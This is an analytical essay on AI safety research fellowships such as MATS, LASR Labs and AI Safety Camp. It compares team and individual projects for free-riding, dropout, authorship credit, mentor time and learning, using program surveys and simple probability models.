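LASR Labs recommends its program to people who like working in a team "with an emphasis on group accountability". In the model, this gives a fellow an extra reason to finish an experiment, because otherwise they have to tell three people who were waiting for it. That reason gets stronger as more teammates depend on the work, so it works against free-riding.

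The course facilitator who estimated the workload of a NeurIPS paper makes a similar argument against writing a first paper alone. Someone without a team has only their own motivation, and may become discouraged and abandon the project when they get stuck. In a fellowship, each team member promises to do something specific before the next weekly call. A fellow who gets stuck can immediately ask for advice or work on the problem with a teammate. The team and its mentor must also give the organisers some kind of result by a fixed date.

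These are good reasons to join a fellowship, but most of them don't depend on having a team project. The facilitator thinks that writing directly to a senior researcher and doing a project under their supervision would usually be worse than a fellowship, because the newcomer would get one to three hours of attention a week, with fewer obligations and no clear deadline. A MATS fellow with an individual project does have a deadline and a mentor who expects progress, but lacks a teammate who needs the work done and knows the code well enough to help.

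Most of the evidence that teams motivate people comes from their members. Chris Leong, who had led a project at AI Safety Camp, wrote in a comment on the fundraising page for its eleventh edition that the weekly meetings kept him accountable. He said that several times he finished work he would otherwise have put off until the next day. Participants interviewed for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* also liked working in groups with some added structure to motivate them. Leong's experience is believable, but he was writing in support of the camp. He was also responsible for the whole project, and arriving at a meeting with nothing to show is more awkward for a lead than for one of four members.

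Accountability to teammates may also work less well when everyone is behind. If three people arrive at a call without having done their tasks, a fourth who is also behind may feel relieved that nobody will complain. A mentor or manager who isn't behind on the same work is more likely to object. At LASR Labs, staff also offer "accountability and productivity assistance".

### What happens when someone leaves

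None of the programs compared here seems to have published data on free-riding, and they have published very little on dropout. AI Safety Camp (2024) reported that a record 159 people took part in its ninth edition, but not how many left early. BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023) says that the student group running SPAR at Berkeley in spring 2023 accepted 38 of 96 applicants. It lists some of the round's write-ups but doesn't say how many participants finished.

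One part-time Australian course did publish its completion rate. Participants had to complete a project and attend 10 of 14 sessions in person, and *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* reports that 19 of the 21 completed the course. The organisers took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each participant and gave 165 back to everyone who finished. A 90% completion rate is impressive for a part-time program, but the deposit may have discouraged less committed people from joining. The course also met in person and wasn't a team fellowship, so an online team program could easily lose more people.

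*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that nobody dropped out of the extension phase and that everyone worked full-time. These fellows were the people least likely to leave, because they had already completed the main program and wanted to continue. They also had funding, whereas fellows in an unpaid program lose no income by leaving and may have a job that becomes easier when they do.

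Suppose, for illustration, that each fellow has a 10% chance of leaving, close to the Australian course's rate, and that each decides independently.

| Fellows on the project | Chance that at least one leaves | Chance that all leave | Planned hours lost if one leaves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 25% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% | 12.5% |

A team of four is more than three times as likely as an individual project to lose a member, but at least one member is almost certain to remain. If one member of a MATS pair leaves after six of the 12 weeks, the pair loses 240 of its 960 hours, and the remaining fellow has to finish the project alone. A full-time team of four would lose the same 240 hours out of 1,920. When a fellow with an individual project leaves, the project normally ends unless the mentor or another fellow takes it over.

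However, a fellow who leaves an individual project doesn't disrupt anyone else's paper. Out of 100 fellows, about ten would leave. If the fellows worked in pairs, about nine of the remaining 90 would lose their partner. In teams of four, about 24 would lose at least one teammate. Larger teams make a project less likely to end when someone leaves, but they expose more fellows to some disruption.

The effect of a departure also depends on who leaves. In the lie-detecting probe example, if the fellow running a few of the 20 combinations left, the team could drop those combinations from the paper. Losing the person who wrote the pipeline could delay the project by weeks, particularly if nobody else understands the code. An AI Safety Camp team that loses its lead also loses the person who proposed the project and chose the members.

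Fellows' decisions to leave probably aren't independent either. A project that is going badly gives everyone a reason to quit at once, and a departure leaves more work for those who stay, some of whom may feel exploited and leave too. In the first version of the model, the remaining fellows work more instead. If one of four fellows leaves, the other three each have a larger share of the benefit and increase their effort from 10 hours to about 13, so the total hours don't change. In practice, it seems more likely that the others will make up the lost work when the person who left wasn't doing much.

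### Remedies

The most direct remedy for free-riding is to make each person's work visible. Macmillan's *15.4 Groups and Relationships*, a psychology textbook chapter, advises students in group projects to take responsibility for specific tasks, give their parts to the group before the deadline and state what each person contributed. Research teams can easily do all three. The early deadline may be the most useful, because the team can spot missing work while there is still time to replace it.

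AI Safety Camp's proposal template lets leads define roles and list the skills each one needs. Named roles make it obvious when someone isn't doing their job, but they can also make a departure more damaging. If only one fellow handles the data, nobody can free-ride on that task unnoticed, but the project will suffer badly if that fellow leaves. A team can reduce this risk by giving each important task an owner and a second person who could take it over, although the second person must spend time learning the work.

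Programs could also use peer assessment, in which teammates rate each other's contributions. A mentor could then learn about useful work that doesn't show up in the code, such as helping a teammate find a bug. None of the programs compared here advertises it. In a team of three, fellows could easily guess who gave which rating, even if the ratings were anonymous, and those who hope to work together again might give everyone full marks. A mentor could learn much of the same by speaking to each fellow separately.

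Programs can also have someone outside the team check on progress. Looking back on SPAR's 2023 round, its Berkeley organisers, BASIS, said they had spent little time overseeing projects during the semester and had been less able to notice which ones were going off track. They wanted to stay better informed in future. Organisers of a similar program at Oxford took a more active part in assigning tasks. According to SPAR's *Mentor*, its compulsory reports are meant to give each project legible outputs. But the midterm report comes about six weeks into a three-month project, which is late to discover that someone has stopped working, and a report the team writes together may not reveal it at all.

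A research manager who talks to fellows regularly could notice free-riding or dropout much sooner. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that MATS turned its "Scholar Support" into research management before that program, in which 63 fellows worked with 20 mentors. Such support needs enough staff. AI Safety Camp's ninth edition had two organisers for 159 participants, too few to follow everyone's work each week. There is no good evidence on how much research managers reduce dropout or free-riding, since MATS changed other things at the same time and had no comparison group without research managers.

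Paying people gives them another reason to stay. When it was raising money for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp described stipends as a commitment device and proposed $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member who said it would help. At ten hours a week for 14 weeks, $1,000 is about $7 an hour. That might let a student avoid taking a second job, but it probably wouldn't keep an engineer on a project they had lost interest in. One former lead who commented on the appeal doubted that stipends made sense. A deposit like the Australian course's costs organisers far less. If they kept the 300 dollars from the two people who didn't finish, it would have covered the 285 dollars in bonuses for those who did. But even a refundable deposit could exclude people who can't spare the money for three months.

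None of these measures settles who does the work when a team member doesn't. At AI Safety Camp it falls to the lead, and before promoting a project, the camp wants to know that its lead won't let the team down. Making one person responsible prevents the common situation in which four people each assume that another will fix the problem. But it doesn't remove the incentive to free-ride, and may even strengthen it, because members know that someone else has to finish anything important.

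The lead's time is also limited, so a lead who works ten hours a week can take over scheduling meetings but can't replace a member who spent ten hours a week on experiments. The team then has to do less or recruit someone new, who needs time to learn the project. In its template, AI Safety Camp suggests that leads prepare for doing less by describing a backup plan and the least ambitious version of the project before they recruit anyone. A team that has already agreed on a smaller version can switch to it in one meeting when a member leaves.

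## Who gets credit for the paper

When a team finishes its paper, every author can list it on a CV, but the order of the names affects how much credit each author gets. In most of machine learning, the first author did most of the work, and the last author is the senior researcher who supervised it. The people in between usually did less than the first author, but readers can't tell how much less. People also cite papers as "Smith et al.", so the first author is usually the only one named when someone mentions the paper. Theoretical papers sometimes list authors alphabetically, in which case the order doesn't show who did more.

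On an individual project, the fellow is normally listed first and the mentor last. A pair has two candidates for first author, and a LASR Labs team has three or four. They usually compromise by naming several co-first authors, with an asterisk beside each name and a footnote saying they contributed equally. One of them still has to be listed first, and short citations give only that person's name, followed by "et al." Conferences generally don't check who did the work, so the footnote's accuracy depends on the authors' honesty.

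### Publication records as a career obstacle

Many fellows want a publication because they think they need one to get a job. At the end of its summer 2023 round, MATS found that 75% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Rocket and colleagues report that over 60% did after the winter 2023-24 round, when it was the most commonly named obstacle, ahead of funding. The number had risen during the summer program but fell during the winter one. MATS staff thought the winter fellows had focused more deliberately on publishable projects and changed direction less often.

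Mentors in the winter round assessed 56 fellows and thought 43 of them (77%) could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year if they wanted to. They thought only 23 could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI lab.

More recent data provide a partial check on this. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of an unsigned 2026 analysis of the program's selection data, covers 51 people whose last MATS round was winter 2023-24 or its extension phase. MATS had tracked at least one publication for 33 of them (65%). That includes publications in any author position, so unless the tracker misses many papers, fewer than 65% got a first-author paper into a top conference, even with two years to do it. The mentors may still have been right, since some fellows will have taken jobs where they didn't need to publish.

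Results look better in a survey of alumni that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, in which seven of the ten respondents from the same round reported a paper at a top conference. But alumni chose whether to answer, and those who had done well were probably more likely to.

Publications have since become common among MATS alumni. Of the 46 people whose last round was the extension phase of winter 2024-25, 37 had at least one, and the median was two. One paper therefore distinguishes an applicant less than it once did, and employers may look more closely at what the applicant contributed to it.

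### Who did what

Some papers include a contribution statement, a short paragraph describing each author's work. *InterpBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing interpretability methods, came out of MATS's winter 2023-24 round and includes a statement that identifies people by their initials. RG implemented the main algorithm and ran the evaluation experiments. IA did the statistical tests and wrote the first draft. Both helped set up the methods the benchmark evaluates, and TK provided the initial code for an earlier algorithm. The mentor, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proposed the original idea, gave advice throughout and did the final editing.

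This is much more useful to an employer than the order of four names. An employer who needs someone to run experiments can see that RG has done it, and one who needs a writer can see that IA produced a full draft. Both can see that the idea came from the mentor. This is probably common in fellowships, since many MATS mentors choose the topic, so even a sole first author may not have shown that they can choose a good research question.

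Larger collaborations have even more to explain. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) studied a large language model at DeepMind. Tom Lieberum led the project and did most of the experiments, but Vladimir Mikulik had proposed it. Matthew Rahtz and Mikulik designed the first version of the code for small models, and János Kramár then extensively redesigned it to work on large ones. The author list doesn't show that the paper depended on this redesign.

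Teams must also decide who counts as an author. Some of the people behind *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) met through MARS, a mentorship program run by a Cambridge student hub. The paper thanks Louis Jaburi in its acknowledgements for contributing the text of a proof in an appendix. *InterpBench* likewise thanks Oam Patel for helping to generate programs that the benchmark uses, whereas TK was an author. There may be good reasons for these decisions, such as how long each person spent on the work, but an outsider couldn't predict who would be an author from the descriptions of the contributions.

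Team membership can be only loosely related to authorship, as in AI Safety Camp's tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025. The camp published a list of projects and their members, generally with the lead first. Across 19 of those teams, the median size was five members, and sizes ranged from three to 23.

In one of the five-person teams, Abram Demski gave weekly talks about his research and met each of the four fellows separately every week. All four helped him revise a paper about his approach, and two of them became co-authors. The other two can say they worked on the project, but they can't list the paper as a publication. If Demski had instead recruited four people to run experiments for a new paper, all of them would probably have expected to be authors.

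The 23-person team studied neural networks that process numerical data over time. If it published one paper with everyone's name on it, an employer would learn almost nothing about what the twelfth author did. Credit can be clearer on a large team when members do separate work. Another project had ten members in two groups, and the US group mainly did individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. The camp's summary describes what three of the members each investigated. Those three could get clearer credit than members of a four-person team with a single paper and no contribution statement.

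Project leads at AI Safety Camp have a natural claim to be first author because they proposed the project, though a member who ran every experiment might reasonably disagree. At LASR Labs, the fellows start as equals, so nobody has an obvious claim. In the lie-detecting probe example, one fellow might do most of the work in the first six weeks by writing the pipeline, and another might do most of the work in the last month by writing the paper.

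### Counting the same paper in different ways

Suppose four fellows and their mentor write a paper, with the mentor listed last. There are several ways to assign credit. Whole counting gives each author one paper. Equal fractional counting gives each a fifth of a paper. First-author counting gives the whole paper to the first author and nothing to anyone else. Harmonic counting is a compromise in which the second author gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on, and the shares add up to one.

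| Method | First fellow | Second fellow | Third fellow | Fourth fellow | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal fractional | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmonic | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| First-author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth fellow can get anything from no credit to credit for a full paper, depending on the counting method. Harmonic counting also suits machine learning badly, because it gives the least credit to the last author, who often had the idea.

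If all four fellows on a team are co-first authors, readers may count the paper differently. A generous reader credits each fellow with a first-author paper, so one paper counts as four. A stricter reader credits each fellow with a quarter of a paper, or ignores the asterisks that mark equal contribution and credits only the first person listed.

A program's results look very different if you count only first authors instead of every fellow named on a paper. LASR Labs advertises three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. With three or four fellows on each, nine to 12 fellows can list a main-conference paper, but only three can be first author.

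The method of counting credit also affects which kind of project is best for a fellow's CV. Suppose a fellow has a 50% chance of finishing a paper alone, 70% in a pair and 90% in a team of four. Suppose also that each project has one mentor, who is also an author, and that each fellow on a project is equally likely to be first author.

| Fellows on the project | Expected credit per fellow, whole counting | Equal fractional counting | First-author counting |
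|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Under whole counting, the team is clearly best. Under first-author counting, a fellow working alone gets more than twice as much expected credit as a team member, although the team is much more likely to finish. Even if a team of four were certain to finish, each fellow would still get less expected credit than one working alone, because each would have only a 25% chance of being first author. The three designs are closer under equal fractional counting, because the mentor gets half of the credit for an individual project but only a fifth for a team project.

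The last column assumes that readers ignore equal-contribution marks. If readers gave every co-first author full credit, this column would match the whole-counting column, and the team would again be best. The best choice for a fellow who mainly wants a first-author paper therefore depends on how employers and PhD programs treat these marks. There seems to be little public evidence about this, and individual readers probably differ.

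### What a shared paper reveals about one fellow

Employers want to know whether an applicant is good at research. A team paper is weaker evidence of this than a solo paper because a strong teammate might have done most of the work.

A simple model shows how much weaker. Suppose that 30% of fellows are strong researchers, and that a team has a 60% chance of getting a paper into a good conference if at least one member is strong, but only a 10% chance otherwise. The employer sees whether there is a paper but knows nothing about who did the work. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given member of a successful team of n fellows is strong is

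0.3 × 0.6 / [0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.1 × 0.7ⁿ]

where 0.7ⁿ is the chance that nobody in the team is strong.

| Fellows on the project | Chance that a fellow is strong, given a paper | Chance that a fellow is strong, given no paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 16% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% |
| 4 | 38% | 23% |

A paper raises the employer's estimate from 30% to 72% for a fellow who worked alone, but only to 38% for a member of a team of four. Failing to get a paper also hurts a team member less. Strong fellows can therefore prove themselves better through an individual project, while a team protects fellows from the effects of one bad project.

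The model probably exaggerates the difference. Employers can read a contribution statement, interview the applicant about the work or check who wrote the code. A fellow with an individual project also has a mentor, so the employer may wonder how much the mentor contributed to its success. The model also leaves out the possibility that four average fellows do better together than any of them would alone. If so, a team paper would be even weaker evidence that a particular member is strong, but it might be good evidence that they can collaborate.

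Readers who don't know how a team divided its work have to guess, and they may give too much credit to the author they have already heard of, who is usually the mentor on a fellowship paper. Fellows can reduce the guessing by describing their own part precisely on their CVs, for example "built the pipeline and ran 12 of the 20 experiments" instead of "co-author".

Explaining what each person contributed may be even more important when a language model screens applications first. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* describes how a language model screened about 2,200 applications for the summer 2026 round, and language models then graded the remaining applicants on research skills, technical work and soft skills. A language model can easily process a clear description of what someone did, but it may have no way to find out what a fourth author contributed if the application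 doesn't explain it.

### References from mentors

A mentor can tell an employer things that an author list doesn't show, such as who noticed that the first experiment was flawed. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It concluded that direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, mattered most in hiring and gave much more information than interviews, credentials or even publications. The organisations had too few senior people to supervise new staff, so they couldn't risk hiring someone who turned out to need a lot of help.

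The people MATS interviewed trusted references from AI safety researchers they knew, whose standards they could judge, but got little from generic academic letters, because professors tend to praise all their students. Some suggested that each fellow should leave with a structured evaluation of qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence.

This conclusion comes from MATS's impressions of a small number of interviews, and MATS has an interest in it because MATS gives fellows access to exactly this kind of mentor. But the conclusion is plausible, and some fellows act on it. One person who joined MATS in early 2026 without a first-author paper at a top conference later advised fellows not to apply for jobs during the main program, because they thought working on the project to earn a good reference was a far better use of the time.

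The alumni survey suggests that publications and references both matter. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A publication is only one way to strengthen a CV, so these answers can't show whether papers or references are more valuable.

MATS's selection data also show that applicants with references from within the field do better. In the summer 2026 round, 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were ranked by at least one mentor stream, compared with 7.2% of those without one. The figure for applicants with a referee from academic AI or machine learning was 11.3%. Much of this gap probably reflects other differences, since people who know someone at an AI safety organisation usually have more relevant experience.

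It's less clear that references or publications identify the people who will do best. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares 86 fellows from an earlier round. Mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the others 7.31. In a group of 59 fellows, information about the referee did not improve predictions that already used the reviewers' scores.

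The score for an applicant's publication record helped predict whether they would publish after MATS. However, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that no feature of an application was a consistently strong predictor of mentors' ratings across three rounds. All the features together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. The analysis covers only accepted applicants, so it can't show how well the same information separates them from rejected ones. Even so, it suggests that a fellow who was fourth author on an earlier paper could easily turn out to be better than one who was first.

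References could make up for some of the credit that fellows lose by working in a team. A mentor can write that the third author had the idea that saved the project. LASR Labs reports that many of its fellows continued working with their supervisors, so they seem to build useful relationships with them. Each fellow in a team of four also gets to know three teammates well. If those teammates later work at AI safety organisations, they can recommend the fellow from direct experience, although a junior colleague's recommendation will carry less weight than a mentor's.

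A mentor has a harder job writing about members of a team. On an individual project, the mentor sees every plan and result the fellow brings to meetings and can judge how much help the fellow needed. When four fellows share a weekly meeting, the mentor may learn most about whoever presents. Some of the organisations MATS interviewed thought three-month projects were already too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. It's harder still to identify someone who does well only with strong teammates. Separate meetings with each fellow would help, but they take four times as long.

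Team projects give mentors better evidence about collaboration, which AI labs value. The organisations wanted people who can find their way around a large shared codebase and coordinate with other teams. They suggested that fellowships let fellows practise proposing changes to shared code, which also leaves a record of who did what. A fellow who worked alone for 12 weeks might be an excellent colleague, but their mentor would have seen little evidence of it.

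References also have a drawback that publications don't. Rocket and colleagues point out that fellows may hide problems from a mentor who will later evaluate them. A fellow who hides a bug could be stuck on it for two weeks. Some fellows can take such problems to a research manager or a teammate instead.

People can also benefit from fellowship work without a paper or a famous mentor. 24 former AI Safety Camp participants answered the survey that the camp's organisers commissioned. Of the 20 who answered a question about applications, 14 had listed their camp work on later ones, and two of those 14 thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job in AI safety. People who found the camp useful were probably more likely to reply. But since the camp's projects often don't lead to a paper, it's encouraging that most of these people thought the work was worth mentioning.

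### Agreeing on authorship early

None of the programs compared here seems to publish a rule for deciding who is an author or whose name comes first, so teams have to settle it themselves or ask their mentor. This is easiest at the start, when nobody knows yet who will do the most work or which rule would put them first, so everyone has a reason to agree to a fair one.

An early agreement can become unfair if circumstances change. Suppose four LASR Labs fellows agree to be co-first authors and each work 480 hours on the paper. A conference then rejects it, three of them start new jobs, and the fourth spends another 1,000 hours improving it. That fellow has done about half of the work but would get the same credit as the others. It would be better for the team to agree on how the order can change than to fix it at the start. For example, they could decide that anyone who leads a major revision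 after the program becomes the sole first author.

The team also needs a rule for people who leave. A fellow who wrote the pipeline and left in week six may have contributed more than one who stayed and ran a few experiments. If leaving meant losing authorship, the team could use that fellow's code without listing them as an author. If everyone who joined became an author, someone who attended two meetings would get the same credit under whole counting as the person who did most of the work.

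One solution is to write the contribution statement before the work starts and update it every few weeks. It would begin as a plan, with names beside tasks such as collecting data, building the pipeline and drafting the paper. If two people think they are leading the same task, they will find out in the first week. The mentor could also use the record months later when writing references.

A team can also give more than one member first authorship by writing more than one paper. One seven-member AI Safety Camp team carried out two projects in 2025, which could become two papers with different first authors. Taking on two projects would be risky for a LASR Labs team, which has 12 weeks and might finish neither. But a team with enough results for a main paper and a shorter workshop paper could have a different fellow lead each one.

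## What fellows learn from mentors and teammates

Many fellows join a program because they don't yet know how to do research. They learn from their mentor and from other fellows. Fellows who share a project divide the mentor's attention but can also teach each other.

### How far a mentor's time goes

MATS considers mentor time its limiting constraint. Rocket and colleagues asked mentors in the winter 2023-24 round what they would have had to give up to take on one more fellow. Of these mentors, 95% said they would have made less progress on their own projects, and 20% said they would have had less time for their other fellows. However, PIBBSS, which pairs researchers from other fields with mentors in AI safety, reports that most of its 2024 mentors rated mentoring as more useful than their typical work. Its mentor survey seems to have had only eight or nine respondents.

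Fellows in the winter MATS round said that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. If all of that time had been one-on-one, the 20 mentors would have averaged more than nine hours a week each with the 63 fellows.

Meeting fellows together takes a mentor much less time than meeting them separately. For the round that began in January 2026, Neel Nanda planned to meet each pair in his stream for an hour and a half a week. With eight fellows, that comes to six hours a week, compared with 12 if he met each fellow separately for the same length of time. A mentor could also use the same six hours for longer meetings with larger teams.

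| Fellows on each project | Mentor's weekly hours for eight fellows, at 1.5 hours per project | Length of each project's meeting if the mentor has six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 3 hours |

If a mentor always spends six hours on eight fellows, each fellow's equal share is 45 minutes, whatever the team size. A fellow in a team of four also hears the two and a quarter hours the mentor spends with their teammates. That's useful when the mentor explains why a result looks too good to be true, but not when the mentor helps one fellow fix a bug while three others wait. The mentor also has two projects to follow instead of eight, and so spends less of each meeting being reminded what happened last week.

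Alternatively, the mentor could take on more fellows. Six hours is enough for four projects at Nanda's rate, which could mean four fellows working alone, eight in pairs or 16 in teams of four. This is a good reason for programs with few mentors to use teams. MATS accepted only 15% of its 429 applicants for the winter round and thought that many of those it narrowly rejected were talented, though a lack of funding also limited the number of places.

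How much fellows lose by sharing a mentor depends on what the mentor teaches. Nanda says his main role is to lend fellows his research taste, his judgement about which problem to choose, when to abandon a dead end and which experiment would settle a question. He thinks these skills take a long time to learn, because feedback is slow, but very little time to use. A few minutes of his advice can therefore improve a team's project as easily as an individual one.

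Advice can improve a project without teaching every fellow to make the same judgement themselves. A fellow with an individual project has to bring a plan each week and hear what is wrong with it. A team of four usually brings one plan, which may be mostly the work of its most confident member. The others hear the criticism but don't get their own ideas tested.

At the end of the winter round, fellows rated how much they had improved on several ten-point scales. On average, they reported gaining 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in depth of technical skill and 1.35 in research taste. These are self-assessments and the differences are small, but they fit Nanda's view that taste is slow to learn.

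One mentor in the winter round switched from group to individual meetings after fellows asked for this through their research manager. Mentors in another stream promised each project an hour a week, plus occasional individual meetings. The mentor of a team of four could meet each member privately three times in 12 weeks by adding only one half-hour meeting a week.

Research managers can save mentors time too. Before the winter round, MATS tried research management with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. Each week, a manager asked every fellow about their progress and obstacles and summarised the answers for Perez. He said the notes gave him almost all the value of his individual check-ins. But 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that managers could use more research experience, so managers are probably better at finding out that a fellow is stuck than at judging the fellow's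 idea.

### Teammates and other fellows

One fellow in the winter round said their mentor knew the project only at a high level. The fellow still got enough guidance from their research manager, another fellow and conversations with others. A second fellow, whose mentor was remote, met them just once a week towards the end, for 20 to 30 minutes, and relied largely on other people for help.

Fellows can learn different things from teammates and from people on other projects. In the lie-detecting probe example, a teammate already knows the code and the data, so they can explain why the probe fails on one model. Both fellows also get to see how someone else tracks down a bug. A fellow on a different project would need half an hour of explanation first, but they may know a method that nobody on the team has heard of. They also have less reason to want the probe to work, because they haven't spent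 six weeks on it.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. If everyone answered both questions, that is about 59 people against 52, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience.

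Rocket and colleagues report that 38% of fellows in the winter 2023-24 round considered mentorship the most valuable part of the program. Half of the rest, or about 31% of all fellows, chose their peers. Together, the two surveys suggest that fellows value their peers about as much as their mentors.

Most MATS fellows work alone or in pairs, so they don't need a large team to benefit from their peers. However, the ratings don't show how much of that benefit was learning. One alumni survey respondent valued a "sense of community", which had let them get to know other fellows and refine their ideas. Others may have been thinking of friends or future jobs. The surveys also can't show whether the same people would have learned more from three teammates.

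Fellows who share an office don't always form a close group. The 2024 PIBBSS fellowship brought its fellows together in London for three months, and they liked working at a shared AI safety office, but PIBBSS still listed better cohort cohesion as an area for improvement. It gives no figures or explanation, but the 12 fellows had very different projects. One studied how to look for consciousness in language models, another worked on the mathematics of learning theory and a third was preparing to write journalism about AI safety. People with such different projects can get along without being able to help each other much. MATS has many more fellows, and several often work on related problems under the same mentor, so it's easier for them to find someone who understands their work.

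Online programs have no office. Five of the 63 fellows in the winter MATS round were entirely remote, and remote fellows reported smaller increases in professional contacts than the others. At AI Safety Camp or in SPAR, a fellow with an individual project might speak to hardly anyone except their mentor. Team projects therefore probably add more to learning in these programs than at LASR Labs, where fellows would meet many other researchers even if each had their own project.

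A fellow can also learn from several partners without joining a larger team, for example through the short joint projects in Nanda's trial phase. Candidates in the winter 2023-24 round also did a lot of pair programming. A candidate who changes partners for each project can see how several people approach research before choosing one of them as a regular partner. The projects are small, so a bad match takes up only a few days.

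### What AI Safety Camp participants learned

Charlie Steiner, an independent AI safety researcher, interviewed participants and mentors from AI Safety Camp for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. Before the interviews, he estimated that 35% of the camp's value came from helping people show their abilities to employers, 25% from the research itself and 15% from learning. Afterwards, he thought 35% came from helping people test whether they were suited to research, 30% from helping them show their abilities and 15% from the research. These are rough personal impressions, and he doesn't say how many people he interviewed.

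People often learned about themselves. Some discovered that they didn't want a career in AI safety research, which Steiner reasonably counts as a success, since finding this out takes only a few months of part-time work. But a team project can be a poor test of whether research suits someone. A fellow who spends the whole time building a pipeline learns whether they like engineering, but may not learn whether they would enjoy choosing research questions. A fellow with an unpleasant teammate could wrongly decide that they dislike research.

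Participants liked working in groups but got surprisingly little from their mentors. Most mentors didn't put in a lot of hours, so their teams made their own decisions. These mentors gave occasional advice and proofread the final report.

This may be because of how the camp found mentors at the time. Its program coordinator replied that in earlier editions the organisers had matched at most a few teams per camp with a suitable mentor. They mostly gave teams a list of willing people to contact after the team had picked a topic. A mentor who joins that late can't help choose the question, which is where Nanda thinks a mentor adds a lot.

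AI Safety Camp had already changed this by the time Steiner published his account, and mentors proposed the projects in the edition then under way. The coordinator said that about three mentors were somewhat or very positive about the experience and three were a little negative. At least half of the teams ended up exploring something different from what their mentor had planned.

Members can now learn from a project lead who works alongside them for at least ten hours a week. That is far more than the two hours a typical MATS fellow got from their mentor, although the lead spends some of that time on their own research. But a lead who was recently a fellow may be no better than the rest of the team at judging whether an experiment is worth running.

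### The cost of specialising

A team often works fastest when everyone does what they are already good at. For example, the strong engineer builds the pipeline, and the person who has written papers before writes the paper. But fellows learn less this way, because they don't practise what they can't yet do.

Suppose a project consists of four equally large tasks: choosing the question and designing the experiments, building the pipeline, running and analysing the experiments, and writing the paper. A fellow working alone for 480 hours spends 120 on each. In a team of four where each fellow takes one task, each spends all 480 hours on it.

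People usually learn most from their first hours of practice at a task. A specialist who spends all their time on one task gets four times as much practice at it as a fellow working alone who splits the same time equally among four tasks. If that extra practice only doubles the improvement, the specialist improves twice as much at their one task as the fellow working alone does at each of the four, but the fellow working alone improves twice as much in total.

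Which fellow is better off depends on what they want to do next. A future research engineer might prefer to spend 480 hours on the pipeline, especially if it means building something too difficult to attempt alone. Someone who wants to lead their own research needs practice at all four tasks. Individual projects can be too shallow for engineers. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job, where the technical problems were harder and the pace was slower.

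In practice, teammates discuss each other's work, so the engineer will learn something about writing by reading drafts. A beginner who works alone may also practise badly, for example by spending 120 hours on a pipeline that a better engineer could have shown them how to build in 40. And individual projects don't always give fellows much practice at choosing the question. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors most commonly shaped that choice in the winter MATS round.

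Teams can get most of the benefits of specialising while still letting every fellow practise the other tasks. Before the first planning meeting, each fellow could write a page on which question the team should study and what result would change their mind. LASR Labs already gives all its fellows some practice at this in week 0. Later, every fellow could take at least one experiment from idea to finished paragraph in the paper. This would be slower than leaving the writing to the best writer, but 20 combinations of models and training provide enough experiments for everyone.

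Programs can also require individual work from people who share a project. MATS, for example, asks fellows for a research plan halfway through the program. In the winter round, each fellow had to describe a danger from AI, explain how research could reduce it and propose a project that would help. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans and gave feedback. A fellow who had spent five weeks on someone else's pipeline would still have had to think about why the project mattered. But such assignments take time away from the paper, as one person complained in the alumni survey.

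### Studies of group and individual learning

Education researchers have compared groups and individuals much more carefully than fellowships have. *Small Group and Individual Learning with Technology* (Lou, Abrami and d'Apollonia, 2001) combined 122 studies of students learning with computers, alone or in small groups. The studies covered 11,317 learners, and most used random assignment or adjusted for differences between the two sets of students.

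Lou and colleagues analyzed what students learned separately from what they produced. To measure learning, researchers tested each student individually afterwards. Students who had worked in groups scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. To measure the product, researchers compared the group's work with that of a student working alone, and groups did better by 0.31 standard deviations.

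Larger groups had a bigger advantage in what they produced but a smaller one in what their members learned.

| Group size | Advantage over individuals in learning | Advantage over individuals in the product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 3–5 | 0.08 | 0.87 |

If fellowships work the same way, a LASR Labs team should write a better paper than a pair, but each of its members should learn slightly less. The first prediction is doubtful because the figure for larger groups' products comes from only eight comparisons, and most of the studies that measured products used sessions of 10 to 60 minutes. The second is doubtful because the difference in learning disappeared when Lou and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, such as whether the students had done group work before.

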